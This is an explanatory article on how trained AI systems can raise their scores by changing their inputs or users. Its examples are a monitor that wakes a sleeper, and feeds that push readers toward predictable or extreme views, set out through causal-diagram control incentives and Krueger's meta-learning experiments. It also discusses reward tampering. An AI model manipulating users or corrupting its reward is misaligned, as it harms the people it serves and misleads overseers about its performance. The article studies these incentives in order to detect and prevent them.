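# Agents that change their own task: incentives to alter the environment or the user instead of solving the problem

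## Two ways to raise a score

Developers train machine-learning systems to raise a score, such as the share of predictions that come true or the number of links people click. Once a system is in use, it often affects the people and situations that its score depends on. It can then raise its score either by getting better at its task or by making the task easier. AI safety researchers study the second method because it can involve manipulating people or disturbing their surroundings without being asked.

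In this example with invented figures, a bedside monitor predicts once a minute what a person will do next and earns one point if it is right. It is right 70% of the time while the person sleeps, because people move in their sleep without much pattern, and 95% of the time once the person is up and busy with a morning routine. The monitor can also sound an alarm, which forfeits that minute's point but wakes the person, who then stays awake.

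Over H minutes, a monitor that lets the person sleep earns 0.70H points on average. One that sounds the alarm in the first minute earns 0.95(H − 1). The alarm comes out ahead when

$$0.95(H-1) > 0.70H, \quad \text{that is, when } H > 3.8.$$

| Minutes counted (H) | Points if the person sleeps | Points if the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 2.85 |
| 60 | 42.00 | 56.05 |

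Over an hour, the alarm adds 14 points to the monitor's score without making it any better at predicting sleepers. To get the same score without the alarm, the monitor would have to predict a sleeping person's movements correctly about 93% of the time, which may be impossible.

The result also depends on how many minutes count. If only three do, the monitor does best by leaving the person alone, even with the same person, alarm and two accuracies. A longer horizon (the number of future steps whose reward counts) leaves more time for later gains to make up for an early loss. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) likewise points out that a recommender system that optimises the sum of its rewards has an incentive to influence its users' future states, because that can make later rewards easier to get.

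Talks.cam's *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (2019), a notice for a University of Cambridge reading group, gives a version of the example in which an agent predicts when someone wants coffee. The agent learns that the person has coffee in the morning, and then learns to wake them when they try to sleep in. Waking them looks like a poor move in itself, but it makes the prediction correct.

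### How a system learns from a score

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. "Never sound the alarm" is one policy for the monitor, and "sound it at once, then predict" is another. A reward is a number the system receives for what it did, such as the monitor's point. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the system was. Training pushes rewards up and losses down. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "standard model" for this general scheme, in which people supply an objective and build a machine that optimises it. He also finds it outside AI, in control theory, economics and statistics.

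In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answers. For the monitor, these could be recordings of past nights, with each minute labelled by the movement that followed. The recordings stay the same whatever the system outputs, so it cannot wake anyone while it learns from them. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward, and then faces a situation its action helped create. Training strengthens whatever actions led to more reward. A monitor trained while in use, with a working alarm and a real sleeper, learns this way.

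Supervised learning normally rests on an assumption that data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. Each example arrives independently of the others, and all of them come from one fixed distribution, meaning one unchanging set of probabilities for what turns up. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, point out that a similar assumption, that the underlying process stays the same, lies behind the everyday practice of splitting a dataset at random into one part for training and another for testing. They set out the usual breakdown of a model's expected squared error at an input x:

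$$\text{expected error}(x) = \sigma^2 + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the error that remains, even with unlimited data, because the model has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from having too little data. The remaining term, σ², is noise, the variation from case to case that the inputs do not explain. Better algorithms and larger datasets can reduce bias and variance, but the error cannot fall below the noise unless the process being predicted changes. The monitor's alarm gets the error below that level by replacing a noisy process with a more regular one. Shmueli and Tafti say that internet platforms can do something similar by pushing users' behaviour towards the values the platform has already predicted. They found no discussion of this strategy in the machine-learning or statistics literature, which takes the outcomes as given.

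The i.i.d. assumption simplifies the mathematics. When it holds, a system also gains nothing by trying to change its inputs, because its outputs cannot affect them. The assumption fails when a system keeps learning from the same users it serves, as many recommender systems do.

### Shift that a system causes itself

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's inputs that is caused by the system's own outputs. A crash predictor that learned from summer data will do badly on snowy roads, but this is ordinary distributional shift because the predictor did not cause the snow. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) similarly distinguishes auto-induced shift from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that behaved well in training follows the wrong goal under new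 conditions that it did not bring about.

The shift takes two forms, and a news feed can cause both. Here x is the user who arrives and y is what that user clicks.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of users or inputs a system encounters. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory stories appeal to readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. This can raise the recommender's measured performance. Suppose a feed has 1,000 readers and predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half of them and 60% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If half of the harder-to-predict group leaves, overall accuracy rises to 80%, and if the whole group leaves, it rises to 90%, even though the feed's predictions haven't improved for any reader.

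Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same people respond differently. Krueger and colleagues draw on psychological research into the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a claim more believable after encountering it. Someone who has seen a fake news story tends to rate it as more accurate afterwards, and so presumably takes more interest in similar stories. In the invented feed, if all 1,000 readers stay but the harder-to-predict group's tastes narrow until the feed predicts them correctly 80% of the time, overall accuracy is 85%.

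Whether a change causes covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the system counts as its input. If the monitor has a sensor that detects whether the person is awake, the alarm causes covariate shift, because the monitor records more waking minutes but people behave the same way when awake. If its only input is the time on the clock, the same alarm causes concept shift, because people now behave differently at 5 a.m. than they did last week.

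A shift does not always show up in the inputs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that starts on the left of a space 70% of the time, with a camera that shows its true side. Then the agent starts on the right 70% of the time instead, and the camera shows a mirror image. The camera still reports "left" in 70% of cases, so a log of observations looks the same as before, and the change may be detectable only once the agent moves.

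### What the score leaves out

If the news feed's accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, the developer can't tell from that number whether the model improved or readers' interests narrowed. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the developer cared about both the end, accurate prediction, and the means of reaching it, but the score measured only the end. They call this a specification problem, because the measure the designer wrote down doesn't fully capture what the designer meant.

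*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), which concerns agents that modify the software around them, offers a way to write the ambiguity down. Let D_A be the distribution of tasks that an agent A meets once it has been in use for long enough for things to settle, and let V(A, t) be its expected reward on a task t. Its overall performance is

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_A}[V(A,t)].$$

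The agent A appears twice on the right-hand side because it both performs the tasks and affects which tasks turn up. Comparing J for an old agent and a new one mixes these two effects. Comparing both agents on tasks drawn from the old agent's distribution avoids this. For the monitor, the mixed comparison shows a long-run gain of 0.25 points a minute (0.95 against 0.70). On sleeping minutes alone, there is no gain, because the monitor predicts no better with the alarm than without it.

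Comparing agents on the same tasks is a useful diagnostic but an incomplete remedy. It is the only comparison a developer can run before release, because the tasks a new agent will bring about do not exist until people start using it. The agent can therefore pass a test on existing data while its effect on users remains unmeasured. The comparison also gives no credit for changes that everybody wants.

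A designer could instead add a penalty to the score for each undesirable way of raising it. Krueger and colleagues consider this intractable in real settings, because the designer would need to put a value on every possible strategy and side effect. They think learning those values from human feedback is more promising, but the same problem can recur. If the score is people's approval, an agent can raise it by changing what people approve of.

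### Shift people want and shift they do not

Some systems are meant to change their own inputs. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and avoids the crash, which makes the alarm's prediction false and changes the distribution of its inputs. This change is desirable because the alarm is meant to reduce crashes. Designers of reinforcement learning systems usually encourage such effects because they want the system to bring about better situations.

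Whether a score rises or falls is a poor guide to whether a shift is welcome. If we grade the collision alarm on how many of the crashes it forecasts take place, each crash it prevents counts as an error. Shmueli and Tafti describe the reverse case, an app meant to reduce stress, on a platform that also predicts its users' mental-health risk. The platform could achieve a low prediction error by making its high-risk predictions come true. Even waking the sleeper would be fine if the person had bought an alarm clock, so we have to judge a shift by what the system was for rather than by its accuracy.

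A harmful shift can also happen without raising the score. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die from pneumonia. Those patients had done well because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the prediction would have made their outcomes worse.

People also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing an argument or seeing new evidence, so a feed built to keep their preferences fixed would do a different kind of harm. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish having no incentive to change preferences from having an incentive to preserve them, and they think the first is often the better aim.

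### Changing the task and corrupting the reward

The monitor that wakes the sleeper earns its points legitimately in a narrow sense, because the person really is awake and the predictions are right. If the monitor instead altered its own tally to add points, researchers would call that reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that calculates or reports the reward so that the number no longer matches what it was meant to measure. The 2026 taxonomy of shifts allows for this distinction by listing a change in the reward mechanism separately from changes in the states an agent meets or in how it observes them.

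An independent recount of the monitor's predictions would expose an inflated tally, but it would miss the monitor that sounds the alarm, because all of that monitor's points are genuine. To catch it, a checker has to ask how the night would have gone if the monitor had left the person alone.

Changing the task and tampering with the reward are hard to tell apart when the reward comes from a person. A news feed is built to predict or obtain a reader's clicks, and those clicks are also used to score it. If the feed changes the reader's tastes, it changes its task, because the reader is part of its environment, but it also changes how its success is measured. Krueger and colleagues count picking articles that manipulate users' interests as tampering with a human-generated reward, though it is also accurate to call it changing the task. The distinction is clear when the person has no part in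 the scoring, as with a sleeper who never sees the points.

### Where the idea came from

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) helped shape the idea. He argues that the way for an algorithm that selects social media content to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than just to show people what they already like, because it is easier to find things that a predictable user will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm could get more clicks by pushing users towards the extremes. He blames such algorithms for part of the damage to democratic politics.

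The passage is an argument about what maximising clicks would favour, and it includes no measurements of what any platform's algorithm had done. A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this in the April 2021 post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. The poster accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did. The poster's reasons were that changing people is hard, and that any gain in predictability might be lost in the noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already want.

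The other publication, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, appeared at a workshop on safe machine learning at the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations. In it, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues asked what kind of training leads a system to act on such an incentive. They built a small environment to test this and found that the answer can depend on the learning algorithm, even when the score stays exactly the same. The 2020 paper grew out of this work and distinguishes between an incentive that is merely present, one that a learner can discover, and one that it goes on to pursue.

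## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

Whether an incentive exists depends on the task, not on what is learning it, so a developer can look for one before training. The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what, with special nodes for an agent's decision and its utility (the quantity it should maximise). *Agent Incentives* (2021) used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means by which its decision changes its utility. The paper also proved that a simple check of the diagram's arrows can rule out such an incentive.

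### Drawing a recommender

One example is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns utility from clicks. Its causal diagram starts with a rectangle for the decision D (which posts to show) and a diamond for the utility U (the number of clicks over the following week). An arrow goes from D to U because people click on some posts more than others.

O₀ stands for the user's opinions before seeing the posts. The system can't read these directly, so it uses a model of them, M, built from past clicks. The arrow from M to D is an information link, because an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe when it chooses. O₁ stands for the user's opinions after seeing the posts. It has an arrow from O₀, because people keep most of their opinions from one week to the next, and another from D, because posts can change minds. An arrow goes from O₁ to U, because opinions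 affect what people click.

$$O_0 \to M \to D, \qquad O_0 \to O_1, \qquad D \to O_1, \qquad D \to U, \qquad O_1 \to U$$

Two routes now lead from the posts to the clicks. The direct route, D → U, represents the developer's intended task of finding posts that this person likes. Russell worried about the other route, D → O₁ → U, which goes through a change in the person.

The arrows show that one thing affects another, but not how or how much. A structural causal influence model adds this information. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from the nodes that point to it and one random input. The random input represents whatever the model leaves out, such as how much free time the user has that week. The decision has no function until the agent picks a policy. After that, the random inputs determine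 the value of every node.

Putting all the randomness into these inputs lets us ask what the same user would have done in the same week had the posts been different. We keep the random inputs as they were, change the posts and recompute.

### What counts as a control incentive

Suppose the system can show either balanced or partisan posts to a user who starts out moderate. Balanced posts leave the user moderate, and partisan posts make the user partisan. The invented figures below give the average number of clicks in a week.

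| | Later opinions moderate | Later opinions partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced posts | 40 | 20 |
| Partisan posts | 30 | 60 |

Only two of these four cells can occur: balanced posts with a moderate user (40 clicks) and partisan posts with a partisan user (60 clicks). The best policy is to show partisan posts. To measure how much of its success depends on changing the user's opinions, we need an impossible cell, partisan posts with a moderate user. If the system showed partisan posts but the user's opinions developed as they would have under balanced ones, it would get 30 clicks.

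That figure is a nested counterfactual, one hypothetical inside another. The inner one is about what opinions the user would have had after balanced posts. The outer one is about how many clicks the partisan posts would get from a user with those opinions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, picture the agent as having two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable of interest, and the other affects it in every other way. Here, one copy would set the user's opinions and the other would set what is on the screen. If changing the first copy changes the number of clicks, there is a control incentive on opinions.

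In symbols, write X_d for the value that a variable X would take if the decision were d, and ε for the random inputs. The nested counterfactual is then

$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon).$$

There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some decision context pa_D (a set of values for what the agent observes) and some alternative decision d for which

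$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 30 and the right-hand side is 60, so there is a control incentive on the user's later opinions.

The definition is broader than it may look, because it requires only that the two sides differ. Suppose partisan posts got 35 clicks from a partisan user instead of 60. The best policy would then be to show balanced posts and leave the user alone. But balanced posts get only 20 clicks from a partisan user, so the two sides are 20 and 40, and there is still a control incentive on opinions. The agent benefits from keeping the user moderate, so a control incentive doesn't imply that the system will change anybody.

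The words "every optimal policy" also narrow the definition. Suppose the original figures still hold, but the system can also show crosswords, which get 60 clicks from anyone, whatever their opinions. Showing crosswords is then an optimal policy that makes no use of opinions, so there is no control incentive on opinions. But showing partisan posts is still optimal, and a system trained on clicks could end up doing either.

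### Checking the arrows

A developer would need to know every function in the model to apply the definition directly, but needs only the diagram to apply the graphical criterion. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through X to the utility.

There can be no incentive without such a path. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the decision, so setting X to the value it would have had under another decision changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X does not affect the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal.

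The proof in the opposite direction builds an example for any diagram with a path from D through X to U. D is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and every other node is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, the nodes after it copy that 0, so the utility is 0. The two utilities differ, so there is a control incentive on X.

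This shows that at least one model with those arrows contains the incentive, which is why the criterion uses the word "admits". Other models with the same arrows may not. If the posts in our example couldn't change anyone's mind, the diagram would look the same but there would be no incentive. We can therefore rule out the incentive when there is no path, but finding a path only gives us a reason to investigate.

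In the recommender, the user's later opinions, O₁, lie on a path from D to U, so the diagram admits a control incentive on them. It also admits one on the clicks, which is harmless because getting clicks is the task. It admits none on O₀, because the posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them. For the bedside monitor, the path runs from the alarm, through whether the person is awake, to the number of correct predictions. This path is the same whether predictions are counted over three minutes or sixty, although sounding the alarm leads to more correct predictions overall only in the longer period.

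### Gains out of reach and side effects

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used an earlier version of the idea, called an intervention incentive. A variable has an intervention incentive if the agent would gain from controlling it, whether or not the agent can. For example, a chess program would gain if its opponent resigned before the first move, so the resignation has an intervention incentive even though the program has no way to cause it. The graphical test removed any information links that could not help the agent decide, and then looked for a path from the variable to the utility. It did not require a path from the decision to the variable.

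The 2019 paper's discussion of its results gives a reason to monitor even variables that are not downstream of any decision. Read literally, the diagram implies that the agent cannot influence them, but the agent may have ways of influencing the world that its designer left out of the diagram.

*Agent Incentives* distinguished whether an agent would gain from controlling a variable from whether it can influence that variable. The paper called the first the value of control and proved a new criterion for it. A control incentive also requires that the agent can influence the variable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to turn on his sprinkler. He would value control over the weather because it affects how green his grass is, but he has no control incentive over it because the sprinkler doesn't change the weather.

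Neither concept covers side effects. Suppose clicks depended only on the posts, so that partisan posts got 60 clicks and balanced ones got 40, whatever the user's opinions. The arrow from O₁ to U would disappear, so the control incentive would too. The system would still show partisan posts, and the user would still end up partisan.

Carey's thesis includes an extended version of the 2021 paper under the title *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, and this version adds a concept for such cases. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves it more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test is that the variable and some utility are both downstream of the decision, though they need not be on the same path. Applied to the recommender, the three tests give these results:

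| Variable | Value of control | Control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a rival site is offline | Possible | No | No |
| The user's later opinions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| How late the user stays up, if this doesn't affect clicks | No | No | Possible |

Carey points out that penalising an agent for an unwanted impact can create a control incentive where there was none. Once the score includes a penalty for moving opinions away from a baseline, it depends on opinions, so the agent has a reason to hold them in place. The designer may want this, for instance if other people are posting extremist content and the feed should counteract it, but the penalty is unsuitable if users should be free to change their minds.

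A control incentive is also not quite the same as intent. Carey discusses a definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), under which an agent intends to influence a variable if some worse policy would have done at least as well had that influence been guaranteed anyway. In the table of clicks, balanced posts would get only 20 clicks from a user who was certain to become partisan, compared with 60 for partisan posts, so under this definition there is no intent to change opinions. Carey adds a reverse test, under which there is intent if the chosen policy would lose its advantage when the user's opinions were as they would be under the other policy. Partisan posts get 30 clicks from a moderate user, fewer than the 40 that balanced posts get, so under this test there is intent. The two tests disagree about this feed even though both have the same graphical criterion as control incentives.

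### What the arrows leave open

The test gives a yes or no answer and doesn't measure the size of the incentive. A diagram looks the same whether changing a user's opinions would bring in one extra click a year or a thousand a day. Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive that a diagram allows actually exists. He suspects a proof may be possible, because a similar result holds for statistical dependence. When a causal graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent in almost all models with that graph. Such a proof would still not show that the typical incentive is large enough to matter. Developers with plenty of experimental data might do better to measure the effect they are worried about instead of using a diagram.

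The criterion also covers only one decision, while a real feed makes thousands. Everitt and colleagues describe two workarounds. The analyst can hold all the other decisions fixed, which is unrealistic when they would adapt, or treat the agent's whole policy as one decision, which makes it unclear which choice an incentive belongs to.

Carey uses a combination lock that opens on 9-9 to show that whether a control incentive exists at one step can depend on what the agent does at another. The agent chooses the two digits one after the other. If its first digit is 9, the second digit matters and there is a control incentive on it. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is, so there is no incentive to control it. Carey defines four versions of the concept to allow for this. They differ in whether the incentive must hold for all policies or just one, and in whether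 only optimal policies count.

Despite this complication, the test can still rule out an incentive. Suppose the analyst replaces every decision but one with a chance node and finds no path from the remaining decision through X to the utility. Carey proves that none of the four versions can then be present at that decision.

A harder problem is that someone has to draw the diagram, and errors in it can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives. Everitt and colleagues cite a result that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, not from correlations alone. Designers often know the relevant arrows, since many follow from how they built the system and what they reward. But even people who agree about the facts can reasonably draw different diagrams.

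Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with the example of a Q-learning system, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the whole system as one agent and use the real reward as its utility, the path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state. If we instead treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the present state and the action. The next state is no longer on the path from action to utility, so the diagram no longer admits a control incentive on it, even though the system and its behavior are the same. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic systems, where one component chooses actions and another scores them.

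This is a serious weakness in a method meant to certify that systems are safe, because a developer could remove a worrying result by redrawing the agent's boundary. In the Q-learning case, the first diagram is more useful, since the estimates come from training on real rewards and reflect the influence of the next state. Carey hopes that more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms could settle which variables should count as decisions, but notes that the answer would still depend on how the analyst describes those mechanisms.

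### Variables that move together

Even with the right diagram, a system can change a variable as if it had a control incentive on it when it has none. Suppose a user's clicks depend on how angry they are and not on what they believe. The diagram then admits a control incentive on anger but not on belief. If the posts that make people angry also make them more extreme, the system will still push beliefs towards the extremes, because anger acts as a proxy for belief. Everitt and colleagues say that understanding proxies formally remains an important open question.

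Armstrong and Gorman (2021) develop a related objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*. Their example is a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, decides that the opponent won because of the weapon, and buys it. The company could remove the matching algorithm's control incentive on players' ranking of the weapons by scoring the algorithm on what players would have bought if their ranking had not changed. This cuts the path from the new ranking to the utility.

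This works if the choice is between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy sword that is no better. The player learns the same things about fighting from either match, and only the ranking differs. The algorithm predicts that a player with the original ranking will buy the cheaper longsword, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

If the flashy sword is instead a flashy mace, a player who loses to it comes to rank maces higher and also learns more about how to use one. The algorithm has data on players who changed in both ways or in neither, but none on players who learned about maces and kept their original ranking, which is the case it has to predict. It could infer that players buy the mace because they rank it higher, in which case the fix works. It could equally infer that they buy it because they know how to use it. Holding the ranking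 fixed then makes no difference, and the algorithm keeps matching new players with mace-wielding opponents.

The problem arises because the two variables have mutual information, meaning that knowing one tells you something about the other. More data may not solve this problem. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that the only players who learn about the mace without changing their ranking are unusual ones, such as an artist who buys it for its looks. The algorithm would then base its approach to everyone on the artist.

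An *Agent Incentives* co-author agreed in the comments that a variable with no control incentive can still be influenced. The co-author explained that the concept captures an agent's instrumental goals, and that influence can also be a side effect. The group had just renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem is worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The mace example supports him, because the algorithm behaves as it did before the fix and the player loses just as much money.

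Another commenter, who had written a paper called *Counterfactual Planning*, argued that removing the incentive still does some good. Suppose a feed shows five posts in sequence, and the user has to click on each one to reach the next. A user clicks on a cat post 50% of the time. The first panda post gets a click only 40% of the time, but anyone who clicks on it grows so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore bring in 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. If the user's tastes stayed as they were, the panda posts would bring in only about 0.66 clicks, so a system scored on those original tastes shows cats and leaves the user's tastes alone. The commenter acknowledged that if every available post changes people's opinions, their opinions will change whatever the system chooses.

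The same commenter suggested dealing with the mace by protecting players' knowledge as well as their ranking. This fixes one case, but the problem returns with the next correlated variable. Each added protection also makes the algorithm worse at predicting what players will actually buy, and the commenter thought that anyone who added many of them might as well pick opponents at random.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the objection into a condition for when removing an incentive is enough. The variable must be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a variable that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most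 people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. One example of ordinary behaviour that does harm is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues describe proving that one is stable as an open challenge.

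## How a learner comes to act on the incentive

A causal diagram can show that an incentive may exist, but not whether a given training method will lead a system to act on it. Krueger and colleagues published the first tests of this in 2020, in two experiments small enough to check by hand.

### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. It is pursued if the trained system performs the behaviour.

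Suppose the bedside monitor is judged on its points over an hour. Sounding the alarm would add 14 points, so the monitor has an incentive to sound it. If the developer trains the monitor by strengthening each action according to the point it earned in that same minute, the incentive stays hidden. The alarm always earns nothing in that minute and a prediction about a sleeper earns 0.70 on average, so training steers the monitor away from the alarm. Training on the hour's total would reveal the incentive, but the monitor still might not act on it, for instance because it never happened to try the alarm.

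Krueger and colleagues describe similar obstacles for a news feed that could gain accuracy by driving away hard-to-predict readers. Learning which articles drive people away may be too difficult, or the feed may gain more by changing the interests of the readers who stay. The researchers also point out that ordinary machine learning already depends on hiding an incentive. A model would score higher on its final test if it were trained on the test answers, so developers keep those answers out of training.

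Myopic training, which uses only the present step's reward, is the obvious way to hide an incentive to change the task. Reinforcement learning methods usually multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and setting γ to zero leaves only the present reward. A change in a system's future inputs can only increase later rewards, so a truly myopic learner gains nothing from causing one. The designer also doesn't have to list every form of manipulation in advance. But the incentive remains, and a change to the training method made for an unrelated reason can expose the learner to it.

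It is hard to tell from a large system's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden. If a feed doesn't learn to change its readers, its training method may be preventing it, or the feed may be too small, undertrained or have missed the behaviour by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly find the behaviour if its training method allowed it. They call these tasks unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

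### A forecast that quiets the next step

In the supervised learning test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both are drawn from normal distributions with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, but the variance of y₁ depends on a hidden state. It is σ² in the noisy state and zero in the quiet state, where y₁ is therefore exactly 0. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both numbers in either state.

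The learner can also influence the state. If its forecast for y₂ is above 0.5, the next step is quiet, and otherwise the next step is noisy. Forecasting c for y₂ gives an expected squared error of

$$\mathbb{E}[(y_2 - c)^2] = 1 + c^2.$$

An honest forecast of 0 therefore costs 1, and a forecast just above 0.5 costs about 1.25. The extra 0.25 buys a quiet next step, which saves σ² on y₁. Adding up the errors on both numbers, the long-run averages per step are

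$$\text{honest: } 1 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{shifted: about } 1.25,$$

so shifting pays whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, it cuts the average error from 2 to 1.25. The learner has become worse at predicting y₂ and no better at predicting a noisy y₁, yet its score has improved.

Ordinary gradient training adjusts a forecast in whichever direction reduces the error on the current example. The slope of 1 + c² is 2c, so on average training pulls the forecast towards zero. This slope does not depend on σ², so the pull is the same however much a quiet next step would reduce the next forecast's error.

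### A prisoner's dilemma against the last move

The reinforcement learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

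In both rows, defecting raises the current reward by 1/2. It also puts the agent in the upper row for the next step, which lowers the reward there by 1. Each defection therefore reduces the total reward by 1/2.

The agent can't observe its last move, so its policy comes down to one probability, p, of defecting. The previous move was cooperative with probability 1 − p, which is worth 1. The present move is cooperative with the same probability, which costs 1/2, and there is a fixed charge of 1/2 on every step. The average reward per step is then

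$$(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) - \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{p}{2}.$$

An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2.

This test reverses the usual moral associations of the game. An agent trained only on the present reward should defect. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its situation later, as the monitor does when it sounds the alarm. Krueger and colleagues therefore count a learner as failing if it cooperates more often than it defects. They also ran versions in which cooperating didn't reduce the present reward, or slightly increased it, to help distinguish a systematic tendency to pursue long-run reward from noise in the learning.

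Their baseline learner was REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero. REINFORCE is a standard method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. If θ is the adjustable number that sets p, through a curve that keeps p between 0 and 1, the average push on θ is

$$p(1-p)\,(\bar r_D - \bar r_C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p),$$

where the two r terms are the average immediate rewards for defecting and cooperating. On average, then, the push is towards defection whatever the value of p. An agent with a fixed policy draws each move independently of the last, so the benefit of having cooperated last time falls equally on both moves and cancels out.

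### Which training methods failed

The baseline learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then kept the tasks and rewards the same but added meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts an inner learning process.

Most of their experiments used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After every interval of T steps, it ranks them and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It copies both the learned parameters and settings such as the learning rate, then randomly perturbs the settings. The ranking used only the reward or loss on the last step of the interval, so the system was not programmed to add up rewards over time.

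Learners trained this way often failed both tests. In the prediction task their forecasts for y₂ rose, and in the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated. Failures were more common when the interval was short, because the outer loop had more chances to act. The researchers also compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more failures in the larger ones, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that gives up present reward and does well later.

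| Training method in the prisoner's dilemma | Reward it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | Present step | Passes |
| REINFORCE inside population-based training | Last step of each interval | Often fails, mainly with short intervals and large populations |
| REINFORCE inside a second REINFORCE loop | Sum over the last T steps | Fails only when T is more than 1 |
| Q-learning | Present step | Fails in some runs after a special start |

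The Q-learning result is the least expected, because that learner had a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. It kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of the five runs the paper shows in detail, and 10 of all 30 runs ended in mostly cooperative play. The researchers had set the first state to "cooperated last time" and given the learner one invented memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection. Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. The runs show that a method with no weight on future reward can still learn to invest in the future, but they give no reason to think it usually will.

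### Why one step's reward can be enough

An outer loop that adds up several rewards would favour cooperation because it works on a longer time scale than the learner inside it, and cooperation brings more reward over more than one step. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation with the outer REINFORCE loop. As expected, cooperation appeared only when the loop summed rewards over more than one step.

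This can't be the full explanation, though, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of a single step. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between an agent's current action and the situation it is in. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it probably faces the better row of the table. The formula −p/2 gives both the long-run average reward and the expected reward on any one step for an agent whose policy has not just changed. Ranking agents by a single step's reward therefore puts cooperators ahead of defectors on average.

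REINFORCE compares the two moves available to one agent, so the effect of its previous move cancels out. Population-based training compares agents with different policies, so the effects of their previous moves remain in the comparison. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one, A1, switches to defecting. Their paper describes the first two steps, and the remaining rows of the table follow from the same rules.

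| Step | A1 | A2 | A3, A4 and A5 | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 onto A2 |
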